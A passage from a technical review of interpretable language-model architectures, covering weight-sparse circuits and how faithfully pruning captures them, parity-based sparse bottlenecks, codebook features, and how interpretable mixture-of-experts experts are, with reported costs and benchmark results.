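Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and the unpruned model did. They could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list.

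Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This is the strongest sign that a circuit in a sparse model can reveal something about a dense one, but the two could share this weakness even if they count brackets differently.

The explanation is also simpler than the model. Gao and colleagues removed redundant parts of the circuit by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the explanation have another 1,217. The researchers think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

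Another circuit, which has been only partly explained, keeps track of a variable's type. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. This resembles an induction head, which also relies on an earlier head to move information to the right position.

Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the team chose them because they looked simple. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

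### How size and sparsity affect the circuits

Gao and colleagues also pruned a dense model with about the same loss on Python code as a sparse one. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were on average roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) found a similar but less consistent pattern in two-layer models trained on simple English stories. On two pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three did, and the difference was smaller.

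If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the model's loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and lowers the loss, partly because each nonzero weight can be in more places, so the pattern of connections can store more information. With 100 times as many places, each weight's location can carry about 6.6 more bits. Each neuron also has fewer nonzero weights, which makes it easier to interpret.

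More training data helped less, because it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published a year later, still lists this as a limitation.

### What is exact and what is approximate

The complete sparse graph is the model itself, so it has no error term. Each neuron's input is an exact sum of only a few terms, compared with 2,048 in a dense model of the same width. But sparsity doesn't divide a logit exactly among the input tokens, because softmax, the activation functions and normalisation remain and cause the same problems for attribution as in an ordinary transformer.

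A pruned circuit only approximates the model, because it replaces every node outside the circuit with that node's average value. Gao and colleagues found that keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and that ablating only the circuit severely damaged it. A stricter test would give each supposedly irrelevant node any value it takes on real text, instead of its average. In early experiments, this test was much harder for the circuits to pass.

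Drori's experiments show that a circuit can perform well and still misrepresent the model. One experiment used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The normal version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

Another experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that used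 only the second name and failed almost completely when the names had the same gender.

Normalisation contributes to the problem because it enlarges whatever is left after pruning, so a few nodes can produce a confident answer that originally needed many. When Drori held the normalisation scales at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

These experiments set removed nodes to zero rather than to their mean values because this gave smaller circuits. Drori suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful but would have required about 100 nodes even for a simple pronoun task. Drori blames the pruning method for these failures and doesn't regard them as evidence against training sparse models.

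### Where the extra compute goes

Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as comparable dense ones. Much of that compute goes into multiplying by zero. If only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a program that treats the matrices as dense wastes 999 of every 1,000 multiplications by a weight. On Nvidia's H100 graphics chip, the units designed for dense matrices can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. The slower part can skip scattered zeros, but Gao and colleagues found it faster than the dense units only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

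The H100's fast units can skip zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This could at most double the speed, and the gain in practice was smaller. Progress with irregular patterns has also been modest. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the first method to beat dense multiplication on chips like the H100 when about half the weights are zero in no fixed pattern. The method speeds up running a model but doesn't address training.

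Training has further costs that faster multiplication by sparse weights would not remove:

- **Adjusting the weights.** To decide which connections to keep, the program calculates an adjustment for every weight, including the zeros. This means multiplying two dense matrices, and would become the main cost if everything else were faster.
- **The optimiser's memory.** The optimiser keeps running averages for every weight. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the most important ones, but training suffered.
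- **The dense start.** The weight limit tightens gradually, so much of the early training uses a model with many nonzero weights.
- **Selecting the largest values.** The program has to do this for both weights and activations, and the standard sorting method is slow.
- **Dead neurons.** Many neurons stop responding to any input, so the computation spent on them is wasted.

Gao and colleagues think these problems can be solved, and say they prioritized quick experiments over efficiency. They had already made selecting the largest values much faster by searching for a cut-off instead of sorting. They also tried tightening the limit within the first few training steps, and some of these schedules gave a similar final loss.

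The researchers think sparse models can't match the efficiency of dense ones, even on specialised hardware. A chip designed for scattered weights would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, which takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. This argument doesn't show how large the gap has to be. It also applies only to irregular patterns of zeros, and the researchers suggest combining sparse weights with expert routing, which switches whole blocks of a model on and off.

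### Bridges to dense models

Instead of running a sparse model in practice, one can use it to explain a dense model. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside a finished dense model with the same number of layers. Before each attention layer and each MLP, a bridge converts vectors between the two models. It converts dense vectors to sparse ones with a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest values, and converts them back with another linear map.

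Training penalises errors in both translations. It also runs hybrids of the two models, which switch from one to the other partway through, and penalises any difference between their predictions and the dense model's. Ideally, training would include hybrids that switch back and forth at any layer, but the number of combinations doubles with each layer, so it includes only those that switch once.

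The researchers tested the bridges on two tasks, using four-layer models. In the first, they gave the models a string that opened with a double quote. They changed the sparse model's channel for quote type to its value for a single quote, translated the change through the bridge, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel for lines that start with words such as "while" and so should end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

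These tests show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that affects the right behaviour, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. The researchers also chose both channels by hand.

Other evidence suggests caution about that step. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to predict the next step in simple logical proofs. Between the dense version's circuits and those of a version with 75% of its weights at zero, the overlap in groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to chance. The overlap in attention heads seemed much higher, but much of it disappeared when Sheng and Fu chose randomly among heads with equal scores. These models lacked the bridges that might have made their circuits more alike.

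### Explaining single weights

A circuit explains what some weights do on one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has a simple explanation across all of the model's training data.

Researchers set one weight in an MLP to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They then gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

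For a good rule, restoring the removed weight only where the rule applies should undo most of the increase in loss, and restoring it only elsewhere should undo little. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0008, that recovers 20%. The score is the lower of 90% and 100% − 20%, which is 80%. A weight counts as explained if the score is at least 75% and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens.

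The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight's average score had to pass reliably across ten more samples of text.

| Model | Weights at zero | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | about 99% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | about 98% | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
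| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | none | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, varied text (Pythia, 70 million parameters) | none | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. Under the strictest test, the share of weights explained was more than six times as large in the sparse model as in the dense one. This may be partly because single weights in the dense models rarely had much effect, which makes any rule harder to confirm. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the test.

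Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim can say that most of a sparse model's parameters are interpretable because they also count the zero weights, which do nothing, as explained. Between 85 and 90% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these may have explanations that the rules couldn't express, because nearly all the rules used only the current token and its neighbours. The percentages also varied by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

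Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does, but it can still add useful detail. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and the rules for its nine input weights include separate ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### Adding sparsity to a trained model

Making a trained model sparse takes much less compute than training a sparse one from scratch, but simply deleting weights harms the model well before almost all of them are gone. Lu and colleagues report that removing half the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model raised its loss by at least 0.23 nats, and removing 70% raised it by at least 2.5 nats.

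Attention patterns are easier to make sparse. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), further training left GPT-2 with 0.22% of its attention connections between tokens, while its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 nats. In an OLMo model, 0.44% remained and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The method reduces the number of tokens that exchange information, but not the number of weights involved in each exchange.

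Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit, which reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. If a unit reads 10 channels and writes to 10, it contributes to 100 entries of W using only 20 numbers, so two sparse matrices can approximate a dense one. For an input vector h, the output is

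hAB = z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + …

where z₁ is what the first unit reads from h and b₁ is the direction it writes to. The fitting procedure limits the number of nonzero entries and minimises the difference between hW and hAB on a sample of real inputs.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way, which left 26.8 million nonzero weights, about 68% fewer than in the original matrices. The loss was 3.90 nats at first and fell to 3.44 after they fine-tuned the nonzero values. A model they trained with the same number of nonzero weights from the start had a loss of 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens in total, under 1% of the 2.9 billion used to train that model.

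This comparison doesn't count the original training of GPT-2, which the decomposition depends on. The saving applies to anyone who already has a trained model, but the result doesn't show a saving when that training is included. The sparse model was also a less restricted version of the OpenAI design, with no limit on activations and about a third of its weights nonzero instead of 1 in 1,000.

On two of four tasks, circuits of similar size worked about equally well in the model trained with sparse weights and in the decomposed model. On the other two, removing the circuit harmed the decomposed model's performance but did little or no harm to that of the model trained with sparse weights. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, but replaced only one matrix in each.

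The sum over units is exact for AB, but AB only approximates W, so the method has the same basic weakness as an SAE when the goal is to explain the original model. After fine-tuning, the sum describes a slightly different model. Yan and colleagues also tried two exact factorisations of a matrix from GPT-2, but their units connected to nearly every channel, and their circuits needed more edges to achieve the same results.

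## Sparse bottlenecks inside each layer

Sparse weights limit how many connections each neuron has. A sparse bottleneck instead limits how many features can be active at once. It takes the vector that a layer is about to process and replaces it with a sum of a few vectors from a long list, called a dictionary:

x̂ = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ

Each f is a feature's direction and each a is a number giving that feature's strength. If the next step multiplies by a matrix W, the result is a₁Wf₁ + a₂Wf₂ + …, so every neuron's input is an exact sum with one term per active feature.

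An SAE's sum has the same form but leaves an error term, because the model keeps using the original vector. With a built-in bottleneck, the next step receives only x̂, so there is no error term. Anything the sum leaves out is unavailable to that step, and the model has to learn to do without it.

### Two earlier attempts

Researchers at Anthropic first tried a softer version, with no dictionary and no fixed limit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the MLP's activation function so that its neurons compete:

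SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

Strong neurons suppress weak ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), hardly changes, while one spread evenly over four neurons shrinks from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This pushes training toward putting each feature on its own neuron.

Used alone, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after it brought the loss back to within about 0.01 nats of standard models in most cases, at sizes up to 50 billion parameters. In blinded tests, evaluators spent a minute or two reading the texts that most activated each neuron. They found a plausible explanation for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. At 50 billion parameters, the figures were only 42% and 33%.

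But the LayerNorm also undid some of the suppression. SoLU turns (1, 0, 1, 0) into about (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0) and (4, 0, 4, 0) into about (2, 0, 2, 0), and LayerNorm rescales both to (1, −1, 1, −1). A feature spread over several neurons can therefore pass through as small activations that someone studying the neurons would overlook. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, its weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words. The check was informal, but Elhage and colleagues took the problem seriously and later lost confidence in their main measure, which considered only the strongest activations.

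A hard limit removes small activations altogether. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) replaced an activation vector with the sum of the *k* vectors closest to it in direction, chosen from a long list of learned vectors. The list is called a codebook and its vectors are called codes. Each chosen code is added with a weight of 1, so a code is either on or off. They added codebooks to the outputs of attention heads or MLPs in existing models, then fine-tuned the models.

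The codes worked well both for reading a model's internal state and for controlling its output. In a small model trained on paths through an artificial system of 100 states, codes identified the current state with 97% precision on average, compared with 71% for the best single neurons. In a language model, switching on codes associated with football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned it from 7.5% to 95%.

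The drop in performance depended on how tightly the number of active codes was limited. A 410-million-parameter model fine-tuned on Wikipedia had a loss of 2.41 nats. With eight active codes per attention head, the loss was 2.74, about the same as for an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. With 100 active codes after each MLP, it was 3.03. Using 16 codebooks per MLP with 64 active codes each lowered the loss to 2.57, but produced a sum of 1,024 codes, which is no longer short.

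Wide codebooks also need a lot of memory and compute, because each layer has to store its codes and compare every vector with all of them. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes a partial bottleneck that keeps only the largest activations in the early layers and leaves the final layers dense.

### Computing directions instead of storing them

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) eliminates the stored dictionary. Its model, the ParityTransformer, computes most feature directions from the feature's index as needed.

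Each entry of a computed direction is either 1/√d or −1/√d, where d is the number of entries in the vector. The sign depends on certain bits of the index written in binary, and each entry has its own selection of bits. The entry is positive if an even number of those bits are ones (even parity) and negative if the number is odd (odd parity).

Suppose d is 4 and the four entries depend on the last bit, the middle bit, the last two bits and the first bit. Index 5 is 101 in binary, which gives (−½, ½, −½, −½). Index 6 is 110, which gives (½, −½, −½, −½). These two directions are orthogonal because their dot product is zero. Some pairs are not orthogonal. Index 1 is 001, which gives (−½, ½, −½, ½), and its dot product with the direction for index 5 is ½.

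Much therefore depends on which bits each entry looks at. Two directions are at right angles when their signs differ in exactly half of the entries. The theory of error-correcting codes, which protect messages from transmission errors, offers large sets of binary strings that all differ from one another in close to half their places. Mack and colleagues used one that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had suggested. It provides up to d² directions and guarantees that the dot product of any two is at most

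2/√d + 1/d

in size. For d = 1,024 this is about 0.06, which means that any two directions differ in between 480 and 544 entries. For d = 2,048 it is about 0.04. These are small overlaps compared with the ½ between three features squeezed into a plane, although the guarantee covers only pairs, and the overlaps of many active features can add up.

For d = 2,048, the model stores 22 bits per entry to generate all the directions. A comparable bottleneck with learned directions would increase the model's size from 1.3 billion to 4.5 billion parameters.

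### Searching for the active features

The model also avoids comparing each vector with the whole dictionary. It arranges the features in levels and searches from the top down. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, this happens before every MLP:

1. The first level has 2,048 features, one for each entry of the vector. The model keeps the 16 entries with the largest absolute values.
2. Each of these features has a fixed set of children among the roughly 30,000 features of the second level, whose directions are computed. The model scores only these children, by taking the dot product of each one's direction with the vector.
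3. It keeps the 32 children with the highest scores, ignoring sign.
4. It adds up the 48 chosen directions, each multiplied by its strength, rescales the sum to the length of the original vector, and passes it to the MLP.

Parity makes the second step fast. A child's index is its parent's index with certain bits flipped, and flipping the same bits always reverses the signs of the same entries. One small table of sign patterns therefore works for every parent, and the model can score all of a parent's children with one matrix multiplication. In a three-level version, each active feature has 256 children, so the model scores at most 4,096 second-level features per token.

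The shortcut skips any feature whose parents are all inactive, however well that feature matches the vector. A parent and child also point in nearly perpendicular directions, so a high score for one does not imply a high score for the other. The model has to learn to arrange its activations so that the search finds the features the MLP needs.

In early experiments, as many as 90% of the features stopped being used. Mack and colleagues solved this by subtracting the running average from each second-level feature's score and dividing by the score's usual spread, which lets features with generally low scores compete. They also tried placing the bottleneck before attention. The loss was similar, but the features seemed harder to interpret, so Mack and colleagues used the bottleneck only for the MLPs.

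### The cost of a parity model

Mack and colleagues trained models with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. They measured how many tokens a dense model of the same size needed to reach nearly the same loss. The last column is the extra tokens multiplied by the extra time per token.

| Parity model | Loss, parity / dense (nats) | Tokens, parity / dense (billions) | Time per token (dense = 1) | Total cost (dense = 1) |
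|---|---|---|---|---|
| 203 million, two levels | 3.158 / 3.135 | 20 / 2.13 | 1.47 | 13.8 |
| 203 million, three levels | 3.133 / 3.135 | 20 / 2.13 | 2.06 | 19.3 |
| 1.3 billion, two levels | 2.808 / 2.828 | 20 / 3.0 | 1.22 | 8.1 |

Mack and colleagues estimate that training at the 1.3-billion-parameter scale takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training a dense model. Their measurements support a factor of 8 at that size, while 14 matches the smaller two-level model. Both are far below the factor of 100 to 1,000 that Gao and colleagues estimated for models with sparse weights. Most of the extra compute is needed because the model learns less from each token. The bottleneck adds only 22% to the large model's training time per token, whereas a bottleneck with learned directions and no hierarchy would more than triple that time.

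The large parity model had nearly the same loss as the dense model and was as capable. It scored 38.5% on HellaSwag and 31.1% on LAMBADA, compared with 37.0% and 29.3% for the dense model.

The true penalty may be higher. The small dense model stopped partway through a schedule planned for 10 billion tokens, before its learning rate had come down, and would probably have needed fewer tokens with a shorter schedule. At the larger size, a dense model stopped early in this way needed 6.8 billion tokens, while one with a schedule designed for a shorter run needed 3 billion. Three billion tokens is very little text for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, so a smaller dense model trained for longer might have reached the same loss with less compute.

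The third reason is that the interpretability tests mostly used a different version of the large model. It was trained with two extra objectives, one that rewards features for varying in strength and one that penalises differences between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Its loss was 2.842 nats, compared with 2.808 for the other version, and its LAMBADA score was 26.4%. The model whose features did well in those tests therefore lost somewhat more capability than the table suggests.

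### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Mack and colleagues compared these features with those of SAEs trained on dense models of similar loss. The table gives results from layer 12 for a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features active, and a Matryoshka SAE, which also learns features at several levels of detail.

| Test | Parity | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (higher is better) | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
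| Automated interpretability (higher is better) | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.891 |
| Feature absorption (lower is better) | 0.01 | 0.807 | 0.180 |

Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to identify a property of a text, such as its language or topic. In automated interpretability, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. Feature absorption is a common fault in SAEs. For example, a feature for words that begin with S may stay inactive on "snake" because a feature for snakes already encodes the first letter.

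Parity features have almost no absorption, perhaps because a fixed direction for snakes can't shift to also encode the first letter. They have only a small advantage in probing, and they are harder to describe than SAE features.

To test steering, the researchers strengthened features linked to each of 100 concepts, such as religion or space, and had a language model rate the resulting text. The best average scores for the concept's presence were low, about 0.23 for the parity model and 0.18 for the SAE, on a scale that runs to 2 and where 0.5 means very subtle hints. The parity model's text also stayed fluent at higher steering strengths.

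Mack and colleagues ran causal tests on three tasks: choosing which of two people receives something, choosing "he" or "she" after an occupation, and completing a range of years with a later number. They changed one, two or four of the 48 active features and checked whether the model switched to a chosen alternative answer. Changing parity features caused the switch more often on all three tasks, though the advantage was smallest on the first, which depends mainly on attention.

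This comparison favours the parity model in at least two ways. First, a single edit could replace one parity feature with another, while an edit to an SAE changed the strength of only one feature. Second, for the pronoun task, the researchers edited layer 6 in the parity model but layer 1 in the dense one. They chose each layer by replacing its output at every position in the text, but then edited only the final position. At layer 1, much of the information about the occupation may still be at the earlier occupation word, where an edit to the final position cannot reach it.

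### What stays outside the sum

The parity sum describes each MLP's input, and the MLP's first matrix preserves the sum. The activation function then combines the 48 contributions to each neuron, so there is no exact way to divide the neuron's output among them.

Rescaling causes the same problem as LayerNorm. Deleting a feature makes the model scale up the remaining ones to restore the original vector's length.

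The sum also doesn't show how features are selected. If the 32nd and 33rd children have scores of 1.01 and 1.00, the first contributes at nearly full strength and the second contributes nothing, and a slightly different text could reverse them. Explaining why a feature was selected requires the full vector and the scores of the competing features.

Attention also takes the full residual stream as input, and that stream bypasses every bottleneck on its way to the logits. Information that no feature represents can therefore still affect the prediction through attention or the direct path, although Mack and colleagues are right that an MLP cannot act on anything missing from its sparse code.

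*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) puts the limit on the other side of the activation function. Its five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP, with at most eight active at a time. Each MLP's output is therefore an exact sum of at most eight learned output vectors, one for each active neuron. Descriptions of the neurons predicted when they would be active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

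The dense model needed only an eighth as many neurons to reach that loss. Across 35 models, the researchers found that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight required an MLP about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. They take this as a sign that larger sparse models need not lose capability, but the largest they trained had only five layers.

### Whether arbitrary directions can have meaning

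The ParityTransformer relies on the hypothesis that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will produce interpretable features if a model trains with it as a sparse bottleneck. This is plausible because, even in an ordinary model, a direction's meaning comes only from what earlier layers write along it and how later layers respond, and training can fit both to a fixed set of directions.

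Training cannot change how the listed directions relate to one another. An ordinary model can give Monday and Tuesday similar directions, so that a neuron can respond to what they share. In the parity dictionary, any two directions are nearly unrelated. This restriction may account for some of the extra training tokens. Testing this would require training the same model with learned directions, which Mack and colleagues did only to compare speed.

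Automated interpretability and probing scores suggest that many parity features have recognisable meanings, but Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that such scores are weak evidence. They trained SAEs on existing language models while holding the feature directions at random values. In one probing test, the random directions scored 0.70, the same as learned ones. When the directions could move up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, automated interpretability was 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. Fully fixed directions did worse at rebuilding the original vectors, explaining 58% of the variation instead of 85%. They also did worse at changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others, scoring about 0.6 instead of 0.73.

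These results partly support the hypothesis, since arbitrary directions can yield features that people find easy to describe. They also mean that high scores don't show that a model uses the features. The parity design addresses this problem because the MLP can use only those features.

An SAE offers no such assurance, even under ideal conditions. In the model with eight active neurons, the vectors that make up each MLP's output are known exactly. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on one layer's output, with the correct number of features and the correct limit on how many could be active. On average, the closest match to a true vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match.

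A feature that the model uses can still have more than one meaning. Mack and colleagues found that positive and negative strengths of the same parity feature usually stood for unrelated concepts, so they count each index as two features when interpreting the model. Strong and weak activations could also differ in meaning, and some features seemed to be hidden this way in SoLU models. The extra objective that rewards variation in strength is partly meant to stop features with several meanings from drowning out the rest, and it improved probing scores in early experiments.

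## Expert routing and separated channels

The ParityTransformer selects a few features for each token, while a mixture-of-experts layer selects a few whole sub-networks. This layer replaces the single MLP in a transformer layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that chooses which experts process each token. Developers adopted the design because it makes large models cheaper to run, so any gain in interpretability applies to models they already build.

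### What routing makes exact

The router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix, which gives every expert a score. It keeps the experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into positive weights, usually with a softmax. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the weights and E₁(x), E₂(x) and so on are the experts' outputs, the layer's output is

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

where every expert outside the selection has a weight of zero. Unembedding is linear, so the same sum splits the layer's share of a logit among the active experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and uses eight per layer. A logit therefore has 384 expert terms, drawn from 6,144 experts.

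Suppose a small layer has experts A, B and C with scores of 2.2, 1.1 and 0, and uses the top two. Softmax over those two scores gives A a weight of 0.75 and B a weight of 0.25. If A's unweighted output would add 4 to a token's logit and B's would subtract 2, their weighted outputs contribute 3 and −0.5, for a total of 2.5. Subtracting A's weighted output lowers the logit by exactly 3, as long as nothing normalises the vector afterwards.

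Now suppose A is removed before the router selects experts. The router picks B and C with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. B's share changes from −0.5 to −1.5, although its output is the same. If C's output would add 8 at full weight, its share is 2, and the layer now contributes 0.5. The logit has fallen by 2, not 3. The sum is exact for the experts that ran, but it doesn't predict what the layer would have done with a different selection.

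Expert selection is easier to analyse than softmax attention. With a plain linear router, expert A scores higher than expert B whenever the difference between their rows of the router matrix has a positive dot product with the router's input x. That dot product is a sum over everything earlier layers have added to the residual stream. Dividing x by its size changes the experts' weights but not which experts are selected. The difficulty is the number of comparisons. When eight of 128 experts are active, each of the eight outscores 120 others, which makes 960 comparisons per token in every layer.

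Each expert is still an ordinary MLP. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* that the whole layer can be written as a single very wide MLP, in which most neurons are off and each neuron's activation is multiplied by its expert's weight. The layer's output is therefore an exact sum over neurons as well as experts, but the activation functions still prevent an exact split among each neuron's inputs.

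### Less superposition in toy models

Exact shares are only useful if each expert does something recognisable. Routing could help because two features that never use the same expert cannot interfere with each other inside an expert.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the idea by adding a router to the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it. A dense network with six dimensions learned roughly 10 of 20 features. Three experts with two dimensions each together learned roughly eight, but each feature could interfere only with others in the same expert. In a larger comparison, with 100 features and 20 dimensions split among the experts, superposition fell as the number of experts rose from 4 to 10 and then 20.

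Their abstract suggests that the improvement may come without a loss of performance. In their experiments, however, the dense network reconstructed the features better at every level of feature sparsity, though its advantage shrank as the number of experts grew. The networks had roughly the same total number of weights, but the mixtures did less computation because they used only a fifth to a quarter of their experts for each input.

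Experts didn't always specialise on their own. Of 1,000 experts trained from ordinary random starting points, 461 represented no feature separately from the rest. Setting up the router to send particular features to particular experts reduced this number to 335. Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a mixture without superposition, with one expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 100 features and up to five active at a time, that would take about 75 million experts.

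### Probing twelve language models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in full-sized language models. They compared six mixture-of-experts models, including OLMoE, Mixtral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with six dense models, mostly pairing models that use a similar number of parameters per token.

Their test covered 58 concepts, such as verbs, fractions in LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics) and loops in computer code. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise it from one to 64 neurons. If one neuron works about as well as 64, the concept probably has its own neuron. They scored each probe with F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of examples it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect probe.

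In the mixture-of-experts models, single neurons often scored almost as high as larger groups. Dense models scored much lower with one neuron, and adding neurons only partly closed the gap. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B. Sparser routing was associated with clearer neurons. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates 6% of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral, which activates 25%.

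The procedure favours the mixtures, though. For every concept, Herbst and colleagues used the best layer and, in a mixture, the best expert. OLMoE has about 1.05 million expert neurons to choose from, compared with about 352,000 MLP neurons in OLMo-7B. The probes for an expert also saw only the tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the classification. This filtering can also unbalance the examples. If 90% of an expert's tokens are verbs, a probe that always answers "verb" has an F1 score of 0.95.

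Herbst and colleagues filtered the tokens to measure how an expert represents the input it receives. This is reasonable for someone who already knows which experts are active, but it makes the comparison with dense models uneven. A fairer comparison would also probe the dense neurons on a preselected group of tokens.

### Labelling whole experts

The researchers then treated the expert as the unit to explain, because there are far fewer experts than neurons or SAE features. They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5.

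The researchers searched 2 million tokens of varied text for passages in which an expert writes a large vector to the residual stream, and kept the 40 with the largest weighted outputs. A high router weight alone isn't enough, because the expert's output may be close to zero. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read 20 of these passages, along with the tokens whose logits the expert raised most, and wrote a one-sentence label. It then used the label to tell 10 other passages for this expert from 10 for its neighbours. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 were often above 0.9.

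Like the early measure for SoLU neurons, this one considers only the strongest activations, so a label can pass without describing what the expert does on ordinary tokens. The failures also show that a few striking examples can lead the labelling model to a poor label. For one OLMoE expert, 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", and the model labelled the expert as completing abbreviations. The expert also completed "j" to "jungle" and "An" to "Answers", so only 30% of the test passages could be identified from the label.

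To check whether the labels predict an expert's effect, Herbst and colleagues had Gemini write 20 test cases for each of 30 OLMoE experts, then checked the cases by hand. For example, they expected one expert to be active at the second "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room" and to raise the logit of "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors in its layer, while in 80% of control cases the router did not select it. But only eight OLMoE experts are active at once, so being selected is nearly enough to reach the top eight. The researchers also measured direct logit attribution rather than removing the experts, so the test doesn't show how the model would behave without them.

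The experts specialized in tasks narrower than a subject but broader than a single word. Some early experts completed partial words, for example by supplying the ends of chemical names. Later experts continued phrases after "and" or "or", or supplied the vocabulary of patents and role-playing games. One expert in Qwen3 responded to the administrative geography of Iran.

An expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX. Herbst and colleagues measured its specialisation by sorting the vocabulary into groups and comparing the tokens it promotes with the layer's average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.05 with 10 broad groups and 0.35 with 5,000 narrow ones. Some of this rise is automatic, because dividing a group into smaller ones can increase the score but never reduce it. The tokens the expert receives were closer to the layer's average, scoring 0.01 and 0.07. Herbst and colleagues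 found the same pattern across OLMoE's late layers and therefore described experts as specialists in tasks rather than subjects.

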